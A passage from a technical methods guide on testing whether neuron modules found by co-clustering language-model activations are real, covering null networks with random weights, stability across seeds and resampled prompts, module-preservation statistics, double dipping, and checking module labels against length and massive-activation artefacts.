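If the search finds equally strong modules after rotation mixes the neurons together, the modules reflect similarities between prompts, and individual neurons have no special role. This is a realistic possibility, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns about as often in the texts that most activate random directions as in those that most activate trained neurons, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Even modules that weaken under rotation may not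 come from training, because an untrained network also applies its activation function to each neuron separately.

Early checkpoints are available for some models, including EleutherAI's Pythia family. A fresh search at each checkpoint will always return the requested number of modules, so the researcher has to track the modules' block mean, or the adjusted Rand index between each checkpoint's neuron groups and the final ones. Applying the final groups to the earlier checkpoints takes less compute, but the search chose those groups to suit the final model, so their block mean would probably rise during training even if every checkpoint had equally strong modules.

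### How to run the search on a null network

1. Run the same prompts through the null network, with the same tokenizer.
2. Build the activation matrix from the same layers, with the same averaging and standardisation.
3. Run the complete search again, with the same number of modules, number of starts and stopping rule. If the original search started from a k-means partition, run k-means on the null matrix too.
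4. Record the block mean, the balance and the strongest single module.
5. Repeat with new random weights, and calculate the p-value with the formula used for shuffled data.

For a rotation, the researcher mixes the token activations before taking absolute values and averaging. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before mixing helps keep a few very active neurons from dominating every mixture. This scaling does not change the original matrix, since the analysis standardises every neuron anyway.

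Networks with random weights need no training, so it is easy to make enough of them to calculate a p-value. A single training run provides only one network at each stage, so a comparison with an early checkpoint from that run can't produce a p-value.

In an untrained network, a neuron's average activation may barely change from prompt to prompt, and standardisation hides this. The researcher should still standardise the activations, because the original analysis includes that step, but should also report how much the neurons vary beforehand.

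### Dead salmons in BERT

*Dead Salmons* uses its title as the name for an error in which a complete analysis finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its basic example is BERT, an older language model from Google, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and found patterns that correlated, at the usual 5 percent significance level, with whether the review was positive. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

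The correlations are a weak argument against interpretability methods because the researchers deliberately did not correct for testing many patterns, and that correction would have removed the correlations. The paper's formal test is more informative. It compares a trained network with 100 randomised ones, instead of with random guessing, on three tasks.

The first was sentiment again, with 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of trained BERT clearly beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. The advantage over the randomised networks grew in later layers, so a larger or more sensitive experiment might have found a significant difference.

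The second task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised networks, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so a network can distinguish "the" from "run" without having learned any grammar.

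In the third task, probes on Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the null networks kept the trained embeddings but had random layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so the probe explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the null results. Training therefore had a clear effect on the layers, but much of the geographical information came from the embeddings.

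### Interpretable features in random networks

Probes learn from labels, whereas co-clustering does not. Sparse autoencoders are a closer comparison, because they also look for structure without labels. They approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on four altered versions of each:

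- the original weights before any training
- random weights with the mean and variance of each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, as a control.

A language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised networks scored relatively low. On several measures, networks with matched weights were also closer to the trained model than the untrained network was, possibly because training changes the size of the weights. Comparing a trained model only with its initial weights could therefore exaggerate how much it learned.

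Heap and colleagues give a simple reason why random layers might preserve features. Suppose that an input *x* combines a few active concepts *z*, so that *x* = D*z*. A random layer that multiplies it by a matrix W produces

W*x* = (WD)*z*

Only the directions that represent the concepts in *z* have changed, so a method that can find the concepts in the input may also find them in the output. In their simulations, small random networks also made input without such concepts easier to describe with a few features, so the architecture may add structure too. They leave open which explanation matters more.

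The networks did differ in how many different tokens each feature responded to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in randomised networks most features responded to only one or a few. For co-clustering, one could similarly try to predict each prompt's module from its word counts alone. If the predictions are as accurate for the trained model as for an untrained one, the modules may reflect vocabulary more than anything the model computes.

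Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and instead restricted parts of the autoencoder to random values. With Gemma-2-2B, the restricted versions almost matched ordinary autoencoders:

| Test | Restricted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
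| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last result is less surprising because it comes from the loosest restriction, which allowed each feature's direction to move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, this is enough to give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any useful direction. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score was only 0.57 to 0.62. The result for detecting concepts is harder to explain this way, because even completely fixed directions came close to the ordinary score. This kind of null tests the method rather than the network. The equivalent for co-clustering is to keep the trained model and replace the modules with random groups of neurons.

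Other studies found large differences between trained and random networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work on models trained on chess games. Autoencoder features reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85 in the trained model and 0.01 in a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language, where rare words already correspond to meaningful concepts.

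But the difference can be large in language models too. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the individual dimensions of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. The average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in random ones, where 0.5 is chance. None of the 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75 in two of the random models, and 11 did in the third. The researchers used only one random version of each model, but the results make it unlikely that every interpretability method finds as much in random networks as in trained ones. The block mean seems especially likely to be high in both, because it rises when neurons respond alike for any reason, including shared vocabulary.

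### Networks trained on something else

*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar, 2026) compared a shuffling test directly with network nulls. It used small networks that take points in space and time as inputs and learn to solve equations from physics. The paper checked whether the networks' activations encoded concepts such as how steeply the solution changes.

Every concept passed the shuffling test by more than five standard deviations. Patil and colleagues concluded that the test was useless, because the concepts vary smoothly from one point to the next and shuffling destroys this smoothness. Almost any network's activations also vary smoothly, so they correlate with a smooth concept much better than with a shuffled one. Similar prompts cause the same problem in language models.

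For their main comparison, they therefore used five untrained networks and 15 networks trained on other equations. A concept passed if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of the scores from these 20 networks. Of 25 concepts, 13 passed with the best autoencoder feature and 16 with a probe on the whole layer.

The concepts that failed may still have been present. One network solved the heat equation with an error of 0.1 percent, but its solution was so smooth that probes recovered most of the concepts almost perfectly even from untrained networks, and no trained network could do noticeably better. The same could easily happen with prompts. If coding and translation prompts share few words, an untrained network may already separate them almost completely. A better test would include prompts with similar vocabulary but different tasks, such as a story about buying apples and an arithmetic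 problem about the same purchase.

Patil and colleagues then wrote down five predictions before training networks on three new equations, and all five held. In one case, a probe recovered the diffusion term with an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.15 at the 95th percentile of the null networks. They also correctly predicted that probe results for the size of the solution, which any network can represent, would not be clearly better than the null. This is good evidence that comparison with the null can distinguish learned structure from generic structure, although the networks had only five layers of 128 units.

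Networks trained on other data are useful because they have been trained but have not learned the content in question. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares small language models with recordings of human brain activity. It uses networks with random weights only to check whether training helps at all. To study the effect of content, it compares models trained on children's stories with models trained on code, because both are trained and evaluated the same way. A researcher could similarly check whether a programming module appears in a model trained on almost no code.

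### Whether structure in a random network is an artefact

Researchers disagree about what it means when a method finds structure in a random network. In the dead-salmon view, the finding is a false positive because the network has no mechanism for sentiment or programming. Heap and colleagues suggest that the method may instead be correctly describing a basic computation, since a random network still preserves or amplifies structure in its input.

 

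The two views fit different claims. Finding an equally strong module in untrained networks is a serious objection to the claim that training gave the model a programming module. It matters little to the narrower claim that certain neurons respond together to programming prompts, because the trained model may still contain that structure, and its later layers may even rely on it. A monitor that recognises code from shared tokens can still work wherever the pattern came from.

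An untrained network's output is close to random, so its neurons do not contribute to any ability to program. If the search finds modules with equally high block means there, a high block mean alone cannot be evidence that the trained model's modules have a function. Two of the groups that Yu and colleagues describe seem especially likely to have close counterparts in an untrained network. One consists of short, direct queries, and the other consists mostly of prompts in languages other than English.

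### When the trained model scores higher

If the trained model's block mean is well above those of the untrained networks, training changed something that the block mean measures, but it did not necessarily create a new division into modules. Training also changes the size of the weights and can produce extreme activations, and either could affect the score. Matching the size of the random weights to that of the trained weights helps account for the first effect. To address extreme activations, the researcher can replace each neuron's values with their ranks in both matrices and repeat the comparison.

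The result can also depend on the measure, so an investigator should choose it in advance, as with shuffled data. *The Standardization Trap* (2026) compares five trained models for tabular data with 12 random copies of each. One measure of how the models process labels together separated the trained models from the copies, but a related measure did not. The researchers conclude that training changed this processing, but not that it changed nothing else.

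Even if the whole partition scores higher than those from the null networks, training may not have produced every module in it, so the researcher should compare each module with each null network's strongest module, as with shuffled data. Modules that pass are good candidates for learned structure, but they could still depend on the particular prompts, be misnamed or have no effect on the model's output.

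## Testing whether the modules return on new inputs and new runs

A module that beats every null model may still depend on one run of the search or one set of prompts. Researchers check this by repeating the analysis with something changed and measuring how much of the module reappears. The table lists these changes from mildest to most severe.

| What changes | What a failure would suggest | How to match the modules |
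|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The same data allow several different partitions | By shared neurons and prompts |
| Sample of prompts from the same collection | The module depends on a few prompts | By shared neurons, and by prompts that are in both samples |
| Number of modules | The boundaries depend on a setting | By how much of each small module lies inside one large module |
| Collection of prompts | The module depends on that collection | By shared neurons |
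| Model, trained again from new random weights | The module is an accident of one training run | By shared prompts, because the neurons no longer correspond |

### Scoring the agreement

For two partitions of the same neurons, the usual score is the adjusted Rand index. It counts pairs of neurons:

adjusted Rand index = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that share a module in both runs. M is the number of pairs that share a module in a single run, averaged over the two runs. E is the value of S expected by chance. It equals the number of pairs that share a module in the first run times the number that do in the second, divided by the total number of pairs.

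Suppose two runs each divide 1,000 neurons into four modules. In the table below, the rows are the first run's modules, the lettered columns are the second run's, and each cell gives the number of neurons the two modules share. The last column gives the highest Jaccard index between each first-run module and any second-run module.

| First run | A | B | C | D | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
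| Programming (400 neurons) | 385 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0.92 |
| Mathematics (300) | 0 | 290 | 0 | 10 | 0.94 |
| Writing (250) | 0 | 0 | 240 | 10 | 0.92 |
| Ethics (50) | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.12 |

Here S is 145,025, M is 157,888 and E is 49,905, so the adjusted Rand index is 0.88. The ethics module has disappeared, even though most readers would take that score as good agreement. Only 10 of its 50 neurons are in module D, the nearest match. Small modules contain few pairs and hardly affect the overall score, so researchers should report a Jaccard index for every module next to the score for the partition.

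*Multiresolution Consensus Clustering in Networks* (Jeub, Sporns and Fortunato, 2017) uses a similarity score adjusted for chance, because a popular unadjusted score overstates the similarity of partitions with many small groups. The Jaccard index has no such adjustment, but its chance level is easy to calculate. For example, two random groups that each contain a tenth of the neurons have an index of about 0.05.

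A co-cluster also contains prompts, so the score depends on whether the researcher compares neurons, prompts or cells (neuron-prompt pairs). If a module returns with the same number of neurons and prompts, and the Jaccard index is 0.80 for each, the index for its cells is only 0.65. Reporting neurons and prompts separately is clearest.

These partition scores assume that each neuron belongs to exactly one module. Saelens and colleagues could not use them on gene modules because the modules overlapped. They used recovery and relevance instead, which also work for comparing two runs.

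### Another seed

Suppose a researcher saves one k-means partition and starts every run of Yu and colleagues' search from it, going through the neurons and prompts in the same order. The search has no other random step, so every run returns the same modules. The adjusted Rand index between runs is 1, but only because each run repeats the same calculation. Testing whether the modules return requires a new starting partition and a new order for each run.

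Jeub and colleagues point out that methods for finding groups in networks often return rather different partitions of similar quality from one run to the next. If ten runs of a co-clustering search reach nearly the same score but have an adjusted Rand index of 0.3 with each other, the scores are too close to justify treating any one partition, even the highest-scoring one, as the model's structure.

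Researchers often run a search many times and keep the best result. They should repeat that whole procedure and compare the results, for example the best of 20 runs with the best of another 20. Two single runs may disagree only because each search stopped too early.

### What sparse autoencoders show about seeds

There is more evidence about how seeds affect sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. In one with about 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent were shared across seeds. They concluded that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

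Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features return across 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. All were trained on the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. A feature counted as returning in another autoencoder if a feature there had a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature returned in about 75 percent of the other autoencoders. About 52 percent of features were stable, returning in at least 95 percent of the others, and about 10 percent were unstable, returning in at most 5 percent.

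The two papers used different models and dictionary sizes, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but both show that one run can contain many features that the next run lacks.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features did much more damage than removing unstable ones, both to the reconstruction of the activations and to GPT-2's predictions. This was true even though they removed four unstable features for every stable one, to account for unstable features being active less often. GPT-5 could also tell the two kinds apart from their descriptions alone with 88 percent accuracy. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 percent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of the unstable descriptions and 32 percent of the stable ones.

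Unstable features rarely returned individually, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Each of the 20 in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time, although the plane was partly recoverable. Many sets of directions describe a plane about equally well, so the set a run returns depends on the seed.

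Neuron modules could behave the same way. Two runs might divide the neurons for programming and mathematics differently but agree on which neurons belong to the combined group. Researchers can check this by merging neighbouring modules and recalculating the Jaccard index. If the merged module returns but its parts do not, the evidence supports reporting one technical module rather than two.

Longer training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. The choice of method had a larger effect. An older kind of autoencoder had fewer than 1 percent unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Choosing the most stable method may therefore mean missing more of the data.

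### Resampled inputs

The next repetition draws new samples from the same collection of prompts. Christian Hennig developed a widely used version of this test in *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability* (2007), which warns that one clustering can contain both very stable and extremely unstable clusters. It therefore scores each cluster separately. For an activation matrix, the steps are:

1. Find the modules in all 7,000 prompts.
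2. Draw 7,000 prompts at random from the same 7,000, with replacement. Some will appear several times, and about 4,425 different prompts will appear at least once.
3. Standardise the new matrix and run the complete search on it with a new seed.
4. For each original module, find the most similar new module and record the Jaccard index. Compare prompts only if they are in the new sample.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, ideally 100 times, and average each module's results.

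R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, which describes Hennig's own software, gives guidelines for the average:

| Average Jaccard index | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | Highly stable |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | Stable |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | There may be a pattern, but its exact members are very doubtful |
| Below 0.60 | Not to be trusted |

The software also counts the runs in which a cluster "dissolves", meaning its index is 0.5 or lower. In the example with four modules, the ethics module dissolved. The 0.5 cutoff has some theoretical justification. The other cutoffs are rules of thumb for ordinary clusters, so anyone who uses them for co-clusters should first check the scores of planted modules of similar size and strength.

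If the collection contains 50 prompts made from one template, a random sample will nearly always include some of them, so a module that responds to the template will look stable. Resampling whole templates, documents or sources instead of single prompts fixes this.

Splitting the collection into two halves is a harder test, because the halves share no prompts. It can also show which neurons have uncertain module membership. Suppose a neuron's true average activation is 0.30 on programming prompts and 0.25 on mathematics prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. With 350 prompts of each kind in each half, the group with the higher measured average will differ between the halves 38 percent of the time. A module may have a reliable core surrounded by many such neurons. Researchers could publish the share of runs in which each neuron returned to its module, so that others can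 use only the core.

Repeating a search on half a million neurons takes a lot of compute. Utro compared ways of estimating the number of clusters in gene expression data and found that faster measures were less accurate. According to R Documentation, fewer than 100 repetitions can still be quite informative, so a slow search is not a good reason to skip the test.

### Another number of modules

Yu and colleagues report that modules labelled programming, mathematics and writing appear in the 3-billion-parameter model whether it is divided into 10, 15 or 20 modules, and they treat this as evidence for their method. But only the labels have been shown to match, and two programming modules might have few neurons in common. One seventh of the prompts came from the coding category, so almost any sensible grouping would have a module that someone could call programming.

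The usual scores are misleading here because partitions with different numbers of modules can't match exactly. If each of ten equal modules splits into two equal halves, the adjusted Rand index between the partitions is only 0.64. Each original module has a Jaccard index of 0.5, so they all count as dissolved under Hennig's rule.

It's more informative to calculate what percentage of each of the 20 smaller modules' neurons come from a single larger module. If the larger modules split neatly, this is 100 percent, while random groups give about 10 percent. The two searches should use separate halves of the prompts. Otherwise they could agree because both fitted the same accidental pattern.

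Researchers can also repeat the analysis with different settings, such as taking the maximum activation over a prompt instead of the average. Saelens and colleagues found that some methods for detecting gene modules did much worse on one dataset when their settings had been chosen on another, while other methods were barely affected.

### A different collection of inputs

The simplest test is to run the search again on a new collection of inputs, such as questions from a programming forum instead of Infinity-Instruct prompts, and compare the neuron groups. If a module doesn't return, its neurons may no longer respond together, or they may still respond together but the search may have grouped them differently.

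Langfelder, Luo and colleagues (2011), in *Is My Network Module Preserved and Reproducible?*, developed statistics for gene modules that separate these possibilities. They keep the original group of genes and measure its correlations in the new data, without searching for modules again. For neurons, this works as follows:

1. Take the neurons of a module found in the first collection, and record their activations on the second.
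2. Measure density, which is how strongly the neurons correlate with each other in the second collection.
3. Measure connectivity, which is whether the pairs that correlated most strongly in the first collection also do so in the second.
4. Calculate the same measures for many random groups of neurons. Subtract the random groups' mean from the module's value, and divide by their standard deviation. The result is a Z score.
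5. Average the Z scores for density and connectivity.

Langfelder and colleagues combine several measures of each kind and call the final average Zsummary. Based on simulations, they suggest that a value above 10 is strong evidence that the module is preserved, 2 to 10 is weak to moderate evidence, and below 2 is no evidence. *Representation Methods of Transcriptomics with Applications in Neuroimmune Biology* notes that these thresholds have become the convention in gene expression research.

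The average correlation in a large module is cheaper to calculate than it looks. A module of 53,000 neurons has 1.4 billion pairs, but if each neuron has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average correlation follows from the variance *V* of the module's mean activation across prompts:

average correlation = (*nV* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of neurons. The random groups should come from the same layers as the module, since neurons in one layer share their input and may correlate for that reason alone.

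A comparison of human and chimpanzee brains shows why the extra statistics are useful. When Langfelder and colleagues searched for modules in both species, one human module of 360 genes seemed to break up. In the chimpanzee data, 155 of its genes belonged to no module, 85 were in one module, 52 in another and 27 in a third. But the correlations between pairs of the 360 genes in humans still predicted those in chimpanzees (r = 0.56). The module was less well preserved than others, but much of its internal pattern remained.

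A real module can also fail to return in new data. Langfelder and colleagues tested 24 genes involved in making cholesterol, which takes place in the liver. They used female mouse liver as the reference and found strong evidence that the module was preserved in male liver, weaker evidence in fat tissue, and none in brain or muscle. Likewise, we should not expect a programming module to be preserved in a collection of recipes. The new collection has to include inputs that involve the module's function, but should differ from the original in other ways, such as source, length and format.

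The main difficulty with using Zsummary on language models is that it depends on module size. A pattern that persists across hundreds of genes is stronger evidence of preservation than one that persists across five, so large modules get higher Z scores. With 53,000 neurons, even a slight excess of correlation over random groups could produce a score far above 10. To compare modules of different sizes, Langfelder and colleagues recommend a second statistic, which ranks the modules on each measure and takes the median rank. The median rank depends much less on size, but it only shows how well modules are preserved relative to each other, so the researcher should also report the correlations themselves.

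The thresholds were tested in only seven simulated scenarios, all modelled on gene data, and may perform differently elsewhere. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a fresh search would find the module, so a careful study would report both the score and whether a fresh search finds it.

### A retrained model

If developers train a model again from new random weights, neuron 500 of the first model has no particular relation to neuron 500 of the second. Comparing lists of neurons is then meaningless. (A model that developers have only fine-tuned is different, because it usually keeps the same neurons with slightly altered weights.)

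Researchers can instead run the same prompts through both models, co-cluster each activation matrix, and compare the two partitions of the prompts with the adjusted Rand index. The comparison needs a baseline, because prompts that share vocabulary may cluster together even in untrained networks. If two untrained networks with different random weights agree as much as the two trained ones do, the agreement between the trained models is not evidence of learned modules.

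A second approach is to pair each neuron in one model with the neuron in the other whose activations correlate most strongly with its own, then check whether neurons that share a module in the first model have partners that share a module in the second. The pairing and the search for modules should use different prompts, since the same chance patterns could otherwise affect both.

A module that does not return in another model may still be real, because two models may divide the same work among their neurons differently. A monitor built for one model needs only that model's modules. Testing across models matters for general claims, such as the claim that language models develop a programming module.

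### Stable groups in data without groups

The technicality example, in which prompts vary smoothly and most lie near the middle, gives very stable modules because the search splits the prompts near the average every time. If the researcher resamples 7,000 prompts, fewer than 1 percent will usually switch groups and the neurons will stay the same, so the Jaccard index is about 0.99 for the prompts and 1 for the neurons. Both modules would count as highly stable under Hennig's guidelines, although there is no gap between the two groups of prompts.

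R Documentation warns that very inflexible methods can produce clusters that are stable but not valid. For example, Yu and colleagues' score favors modules of similar size, which could make the search cut a continuum at the same places each time.

Biologists had this problem with consensus clustering, a popular way to combine many runs. The method repeatedly clusters random subsets of the data, often 80 percent of the samples, and records how often each pair of samples lands in the same group. A heat map of these frequencies shows bright blocks when the same pairs are repeatedly grouped together. Researchers commonly took crisp blocks as evidence that the groups were real, and chose the number of groups that gave the clearest blocks.

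Simulations showed that the blocks can be just as sharp when the data contain no groups. Consensus clustering divided an even, disc-shaped cloud of samples into two, three or four apparently stable clusters. In a study of glioblastoma, a brain cancer, it had produced four sharp blocks of tumours. Artificial data with the same correlations between genes, but no groups, produced four blocks that looked equally sharp, so the heat map could not distinguish the real data from the artificial data. The tumour types may still be real, and other measures did find more structure in the real data.

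John, Watson and colleagues (2020) likewise found in *M3C* that the standard method is biased towards larger numbers of clusters and produces many false positives. They address this by comparing the real data with simulated reference data. For neurons, this means also running the complete stability analysis on the covariance-keeping null. If modules from the real activations have an average Jaccard index of 0.90 and those from the null have 0.89, the stability is not evidence of separate groups.

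Jeub and colleagues built a null model into the consensus step. They tested it on artificial networks with planted groups, including some with so many links between groups that the groups were barely distinguishable. In those networks, an earlier consensus method returned groups essentially unrelated to the planted ones, whereas theirs returned none. Their method needs many runs; with too few, it finds no groups even where they are clear.

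Stability is more informative for sparse autoencoders. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. But runs can disagree in far more ways about a dictionary of 16,384 features than about a partition into ten modules, which a few strong gradients could keep similar from run to run. The result is therefore a good reason to measure stability, though it only weakly suggests that doing so will expose false co-clusters.

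### Double dipping

Using the same data to find a module and to test whether its neurons are significantly more active on its prompts than on others is double dipping. The same problem arises with clusters of cells. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned neuroscientists about such circular analyses in 2009.

In the earlier noise example, each neuron joins the best of ten groups of prompts. Each group has a 5 percent chance of passing an ordinary one-sided test at the 5 percent level, so about 40 percent of neurons would appear significantly more active on their group, rather than 5 percent.

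Selective inference uses the same data to find and test the clusters, but corrects the test to account for this. Lucy Gao, Jacob Bien and Daniela Witten developed a version for clusters. An ordinary p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups had the same average. They calculate this probability only over datasets in which the algorithm would have returned the same two clusters, so a large difference alone is no longer enough to produce a small p-value.

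The correction requires a mathematical description of when the algorithm returns a given result. Gao, Bien and Witten worked this out for hierarchical clustering with normally distributed noise. Their test doesn't apply directly to Yu and colleagues' search, because the search makes a long series of moves that depend on each other and the noise in neurons is correlated. The test also checks only whether the groups have different averages, which is true even of the two ends of a gradient.

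Data thinning splits every number into two independent parts, one for finding the clusters and one for testing them. If a value *x* has normally distributed noise with a known variance σ², the researcher draws a random number *e* with mean 0 and variance σ²/4 and calculates

first part = *x*/2 + *e*

second part = *x*/2 − *e*

Both parts contain half of the signal, and their noise is independent. This method suits measurements whose error is well understood, such as some counts of gene transcripts. But a language model normally computes the same activations each time it processes a prompt, so there is no obvious measurement error whose variance could be used as σ². New prompts are also easy to get, so it is simpler to test on data that the search has never seen.

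### Holding out neurons and inputs together

Testing on new prompts can reintroduce double dipping, because the researcher has to assign each new prompt to a module. This happens if they assign a prompt to the module whose neurons respond most strongly to it and then use the same responses to calculate the block mean.

Art Owen and Patrick Perry's bi-cross-validation avoids this by holding out rows and columns of a matrix at the same time. An adaptation for modules has these steps:

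1. Set aside some prompts for testing, preferably from other sources. Calculate each neuron's mean and standard deviation on the remaining prompts, and use these values to standardise both sets.
2. Run the search on the remaining prompts and keep the neuron groups.
3. Randomly divide the neurons of each module into two halves.
4. For each test prompt, average the activations of the first half of every module. Assign the prompt to the module with the highest average.
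5. Record the average activation of the second half of that module on the prompt.
6. Average the results from step 5 over all test prompts. Then exchange the halves, repeat with other random divisions, and average again.

Suppose that a test prompt gives these averages:

| Module | First half | Second half | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
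| Writing | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The researcher uses the first halves to assign the prompt to programming, so the recorded value is 0.6. If the researcher had used all the neurons for both steps, the prompt would have gone to mathematics with a value of 0.85. Choosing the highest value and reporting it makes the result too high on average. With the split, the researcher doesn't use the reported activations to form the neuron groups or assign the prompt.

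For independent noise, the result is zero on average, regardless of module size. For real modules, the researcher can compare it with the block mean on the original prompts. Yu and colleagues used their held-out prompts only to test the classifier, so they don't report this comparison. Their modules are so large that noise could account for only a small part of the 0.70, so the value would probably fall only slightly on new prompts from the same collection. Prompts from a different collection would be a more demanding test.

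Neurons in the same layer can share quirks, which would make the two halves less independent. A stricter version assigns each layer entirely to one half.

The method can also help choose the number of modules. For each candidate number, the researcher can predict each second-half neuron's activation on a test prompt from that neuron's average on the original prompts in the assigned module, then choose the number with the lowest squared error. The error should be lowest at an intermediate number, because too few modules give crude predictions and too many give averages based on too few prompts. The block mean is unsuitable for this choice because it tends to rise with the number of modules, even on new prompts.

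A smooth gradient passes this test too. In the technicality example, the first half of the neurons would show which side of the average a new prompt is on, and the second half would give a block mean of 0.56, as in the original data. Dividing the gradient into more pieces would also improve the predictions, as long as each piece had enough prompts. A good result on held-out data is strong evidence that the neurons vary together on new inputs, but testing for separate groups still requires the covariance-keeping null and a look at how the prompts are distributed.

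## Testing whether a module's label is right

A module can pass every null-model test and reappear on new inputs without anyone knowing what it responds to. Its label is a guess about what its prompts have in common, and prompts usually share many features.

### How a module gets its name

Yu and colleagues named their modules in four steps:

1. For every prompt, average the activations of all the module's neurons.
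2. Select the prompts with the highest averages.
3. Put the selected prompts of all the modules into one request, and ask a language model to describe what each group has in common.
4. Turn each description into a short label.

The paper gives descriptions of five modules. One contains prompts that give the model a role or a detailed task, another contains requests for stories and screenplays, and a third contains problems from programming competitions. A fourth is described as "Short, Direct Queries", and the last as content in languages other than English. For that last module, the language model wrote that the tasks varied and only the language was shared.

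If length and language define two of the five modules, they could also contribute to the other three, where they are harder to notice. A programming competition problem has a long statement, a specified input and output format, and worked examples. Someone who reads twenty of them will call the group "programming", but the prompts are also all long and full of numbers.

A language model asked what a module's top prompts have in common will probably find a theme in any group, because the question implies that there is one. Yu and colleagues conclude that all their modules correspond to interpretable functions, but they report no labels for random groups of neurons. A researcher could mix in the top prompts of random groups, without saying which groups are random, and allow the answer "no common theme". If the random groups get equally convincing names, a convincing name is not evidence that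 a module is real.

The top prompts may also be unrepresentative. A module with 700 prompts could have 20 programming problems at the top and a mixture of topics below. It is safer to show the language model a sample of prompts from the whole range of activation, including some that barely activate the module.

### How length gets into the average

Averaging over tokens can make a neuron seem to respond to short prompts when it responds only to the start of a text. If its absolute activation is *F* on the first token and *m* on average on the others, its average over a prompt of *T* tokens is

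average = *m* + (*F* − *m*) / *T*

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the first token and averages 0.1 on the others, whatever the prompt's topic. Its average activation is 0.35 over a prompt of 20 tokens and 0.11 over one of 500. If a tenth of the prompts have 20 tokens and the rest have 500, the standardised average is 3.0 on every short prompt and −0.33 on every long one. Real neurons also vary for other reasons, which would make the contrast smaller. A neuron that is less active on the first token than on the others seems to respond more strongly to long prompts.

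In most language models, the first token has "massive activations", extreme values in a few dimensions of the model's internal state. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), these values can be hundreds or thousands of times those of other tokens. The spikes depend far more on a token's position than on its meaning. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested the whole vocabulary of Qwen2.5-7B and found that 98.4 percent of tokens trigger spikes in first position but rarely do so later in a text. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed spikes even in sequences of random tokens. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they traced the spikes mainly to three neurons in the second layer.

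Three neurons would hardly affect a module of thousands, but the spikes also change the input to later layers. Each layer rescales its input before using it, and Sun and colleagues found that this rescaling gives spiking tokens almost the same vector, whatever the word. Many neurons therefore probably have nearly the same activation on the first token of every prompt, and that token's weight in the average depends only on the prompt's length. In Qwen2.5-7B, the spikes appear in layers 4 and 5 and disappear in the last two of the 28 layers, so the effect could reach most layers.

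The same tokens are often "attention sinks", which receive much of later tokens' attention regardless of meaning. Mao and colleagues found that in Llama-3.2-1B, 89 percent of attention goes to the first token just after the spike appears.

Activations can also spike on full stops and line breaks. The models in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) had pronounced spikes on "Summer" and the first full stop in "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." Code contains many line breaks, so a neuron's average activation could also depend on a prompt's format.

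Chat models add another source of error, because their software usually wraps each prompt in fixed template text. A 25-token template makes up half of the tokens averaged for a prompt with 25 tokens of its own, but 5 percent for a prompt with 475.

A researcher can leave out the template, the first token and any other token with a spike, then run the search again. If the "short queries" module disappears, it probably came from the averaging. If it remains, its neurons may respond to short questions or to something else that short questions share.

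### Neurons that respond to a language

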